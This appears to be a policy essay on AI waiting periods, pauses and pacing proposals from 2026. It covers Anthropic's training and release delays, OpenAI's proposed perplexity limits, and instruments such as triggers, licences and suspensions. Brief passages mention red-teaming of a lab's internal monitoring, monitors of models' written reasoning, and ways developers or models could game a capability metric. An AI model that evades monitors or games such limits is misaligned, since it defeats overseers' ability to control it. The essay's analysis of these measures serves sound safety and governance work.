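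## Waiting periods, pauses and reversible decisions

When evidence cannot arrive before a decision deadline, a developer or regulator can sometimes postpone the deadline. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to learn something useful. Delay also costs money, weakens the developer's market position and postpones the model's benefits.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Let *V*₀ be the expected value of deciding today, *V*₁ the expected value of deciding once the evidence is in, *q* the chance that the evidence arrives during the wait, and *c* the cost of waiting. Waiting pays if

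*q* × (*V*₁ − *V*₀) > *c*.

Suppose a new model will bring in $500 million, but there is a 10% chance that it has a fault that would do $2 billion of harm, for a net loss of $1.5 billion. Releasing it today is worth 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 1,500, or $300 million on average. A month of testing would catch the fault 80% of the time, and the developer would then cancel the release, so the chance of releasing a faulty model would fall to 2%. Deciding after the test is worth 0.9 × 500 − 0.02 × 1,500, or $420 million on average, so the evidence is worth $120 million. If a month's delay costs $50 million, waiting for the test gains $70 million, while waiting a month without running the test loses $50 million. If the result may not arrive within the month, waiting is worthwhile only if the monthly chance of getting it is above 42%.

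These sums include the harm to everyone. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would make $300 million even from a faulty release. No test result would change its decision, so it would not wait for one. This is a good reason to let someone other than the developer set the waiting period.

Waiting is also worth less when the developer can reverse the decision. If it could withdraw the faulty model after a net loss of only $200 million, releasing immediately would be worth $430 million, and the test would add only $16 million, less than the month's delay would cost. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible, the chance of learning more is itself a reason to hold back. A developer should therefore wait longer before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model on its own servers.

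### Anthropic's measures of 30 November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced delays to three kinds of decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For one of these, the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay.

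Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As a third measure, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

The release pause is the best designed of these measures under the decision rule, because it lasts until the required improvement is made. The 14-day wait ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. If a flaw takes 20 working days to find on average, a reviewer has a 39% chance of finding it in 14 calendar days, 88% in 60 and 96% in 90. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, a week longer than the wait allows. The promise to wait also leaves staff free to use the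 new model for other work, where it could still do damage. Even so, two weeks gives reviewers a chance they did not have before, because developers can otherwise start using a model on the day it becomes useful.

### How much do the delays slow AI progress?

Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's simulation assumes research continues during the delay and probably underestimates the delay's effect slightly. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the postponed run can make up most of the lost time.

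The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. It does not cover how much safer the next model will be, how much harder its weights will be to steal, or whether other developers will follow Anthropic's example. If six weeks of security work halved the chance of a theft, the delay could be well worthwhile even if it hardly slowed progress.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect if developers applied them to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

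| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60–90 for Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same simulation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. They also quote Amodei's view that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day waiting period would provide about a sixth of one year.

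The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Lifland is more positive about waiting periods but would make them longer, and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

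### The July letter and OpenAI's capability limits

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. The letter did not ask for a pause. It argued that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

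Such an option can be valuable even if nobody uses it, but somebody has to prepare it in advance. If inspectors need two years to work out how to check that a rival has stopped training, they cannot support an agreement next spring.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and need adequate safeguards before passing each one. Landymore (2026) quotes Altman in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow.

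An enforceable limit needs a number. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

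Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor models well enough. One possible condition for going lower is having a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss would make a poor limit by itself, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could manipulate it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability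 scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities grew about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). At that rate, six months of ordinary progress would take leading developers almost a year, but Ivanov considers it far from certain that the same rate would hold for them.

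Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's perplexity per token look lower. If two equally good models have a total loss of 14 on the same passage, the one that divides it into 20 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the one that divides it into 28 has a loss of 0.50. An independent tester could correct for this by testing every model on the same texts and dividing the loss by the number of characters.

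Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a model that could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity because it never produces the letter Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also warn of an "overhang", a stock of discoveries that developers make during the limit and can use all at once when it ends. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary limit gives people more time unless the later burst of progress outweighs the delay. Their conclusion seems right if the limit comes with independent auditors and some restriction on reinforcement learning. Without these, the limit would mostly change how developers make their models more capable.

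### Triggers, licences, reviews and suspensions

A rule can build in a stop in several ways, which differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Instrument | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Software, or staff following a fixed rule | A measurement that crosses a preset line | Seconds to days | Software stops the activity, but a rule that relies on staff fails |
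| Expiring licence | The developer applies and a regulator decides | The record since the last licence | On a fixed date | The activity must stop |
| Mandatory review | Legislators or a regulator | Whatever has accumulated since the last review | Months to years | The activity continues |
| Emergency suspension | A government or court | Early signs of danger | Hours to days | The activity continues |

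American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that the exchanges wrote this rule when everyone was calm. Stopping rules for a single release work in the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a slower version, where a model approaching a dangerous level of capability must get stronger protection.

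A trigger for a whole company would need broader measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A regulator could require a developer to halt capabilities research if AI performed more than a set share of the research while oversight of its agents stayed below a set standard. But imprecise measurements would make the trigger imprecise, and in August Anthropic could not tell whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research.

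Under an expiring licence, the developer has to produce the evidence, because it must stop if it can't justify a renewal. In the European Union, a company's first authorisation for a new medicine generally lasts five years. Anthropic would release about 30 Opus models in that time at its recent pace, so an AI licence would need to be much shorter. Sixty days could be enough to judge a model on near misses, but not on serious incidents. Officials might also hesitate to let a licence lapse if customers depended on the model. DoorDash, for example, would need six months to replace one. Short licences are therefore more practical for internal use and limited trials than for widely used products.

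Mandatory reviews of a law are too infrequent to correct decisions about individual models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Such reviews are better suited to correcting the law itself, for example by fixing a definition of "incident" that leaves out break-ins.

Emergency suspension is fast enough, but officials have to act on weak evidence, as they did with Fable 5. Amodei wants the government to be able to block commercial releases and also internal training and use, under a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

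One improvement would be for suspension orders to take effect immediately but lapse after 14 days unless officials showed an independent panel their evidence. For Fable 5, officials would have had to do so by 26 June, four days before the controls ended. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", so officials and developers should also rehearse a suspension.

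### Objections to waiting

A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pause pledge in February, and Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that each company can slow itself but none can slow the others. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay could use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. If Lifland is right that the delay would set progress back by only two or three days, it would use up little of the lead but also do little to slow development. Longer waits would use up more of the lead, and the best way to address that is to apply them to every developer. A law could cover American developers, but a slowdown of several years would need China's agreement. Rivals can sometimes check each other's compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did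 by allowing inspections of their missile sites from the late 1980s, although training runs are harder to count than missiles.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, postponing it by six weeks would result in about 115,000 more deaths, and postponing it by two and a half days would result in about 7,000. Supporters of waiting can reply that a catastrophe might destroy the benefits altogether. A six-week delay loses about 0.2% of benefits that would otherwise last 50 years, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing them all by more than 0.2 percentage points. This reply is strong for catastrophic risks but weak for ordinary faults. It also does not help the people who die during the delay,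 which is a good reason to keep existing models available and to give medical researchers early access to new ones when that is safe enough.

Temporary rules can outlive their purpose. Britain introduced income tax in 1799 to pay for a war, and revived it in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax still expires every April, and Parliament renews it every year. An expiry date achieves little if renewal is routine. A better rule would require supporters of each extension to justify it with new evidence. Some pauses do end. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new system for reviewing such work.

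The hardest objection to answer is that people may waste the extra time. If nobody runs a new test or fixes a known weakness during a six-week pause, it only postpones the same decision. Biologists avoided this when they were worried about combining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments and called for an international meeting on the risks. Seven months later, participants met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on precautions matched to the danger of each kind of experiment, so most of the work could resume. An AI developer could likewise announce, before a pause begins, which tests it will run, who will run them and which results would make it wait longer.
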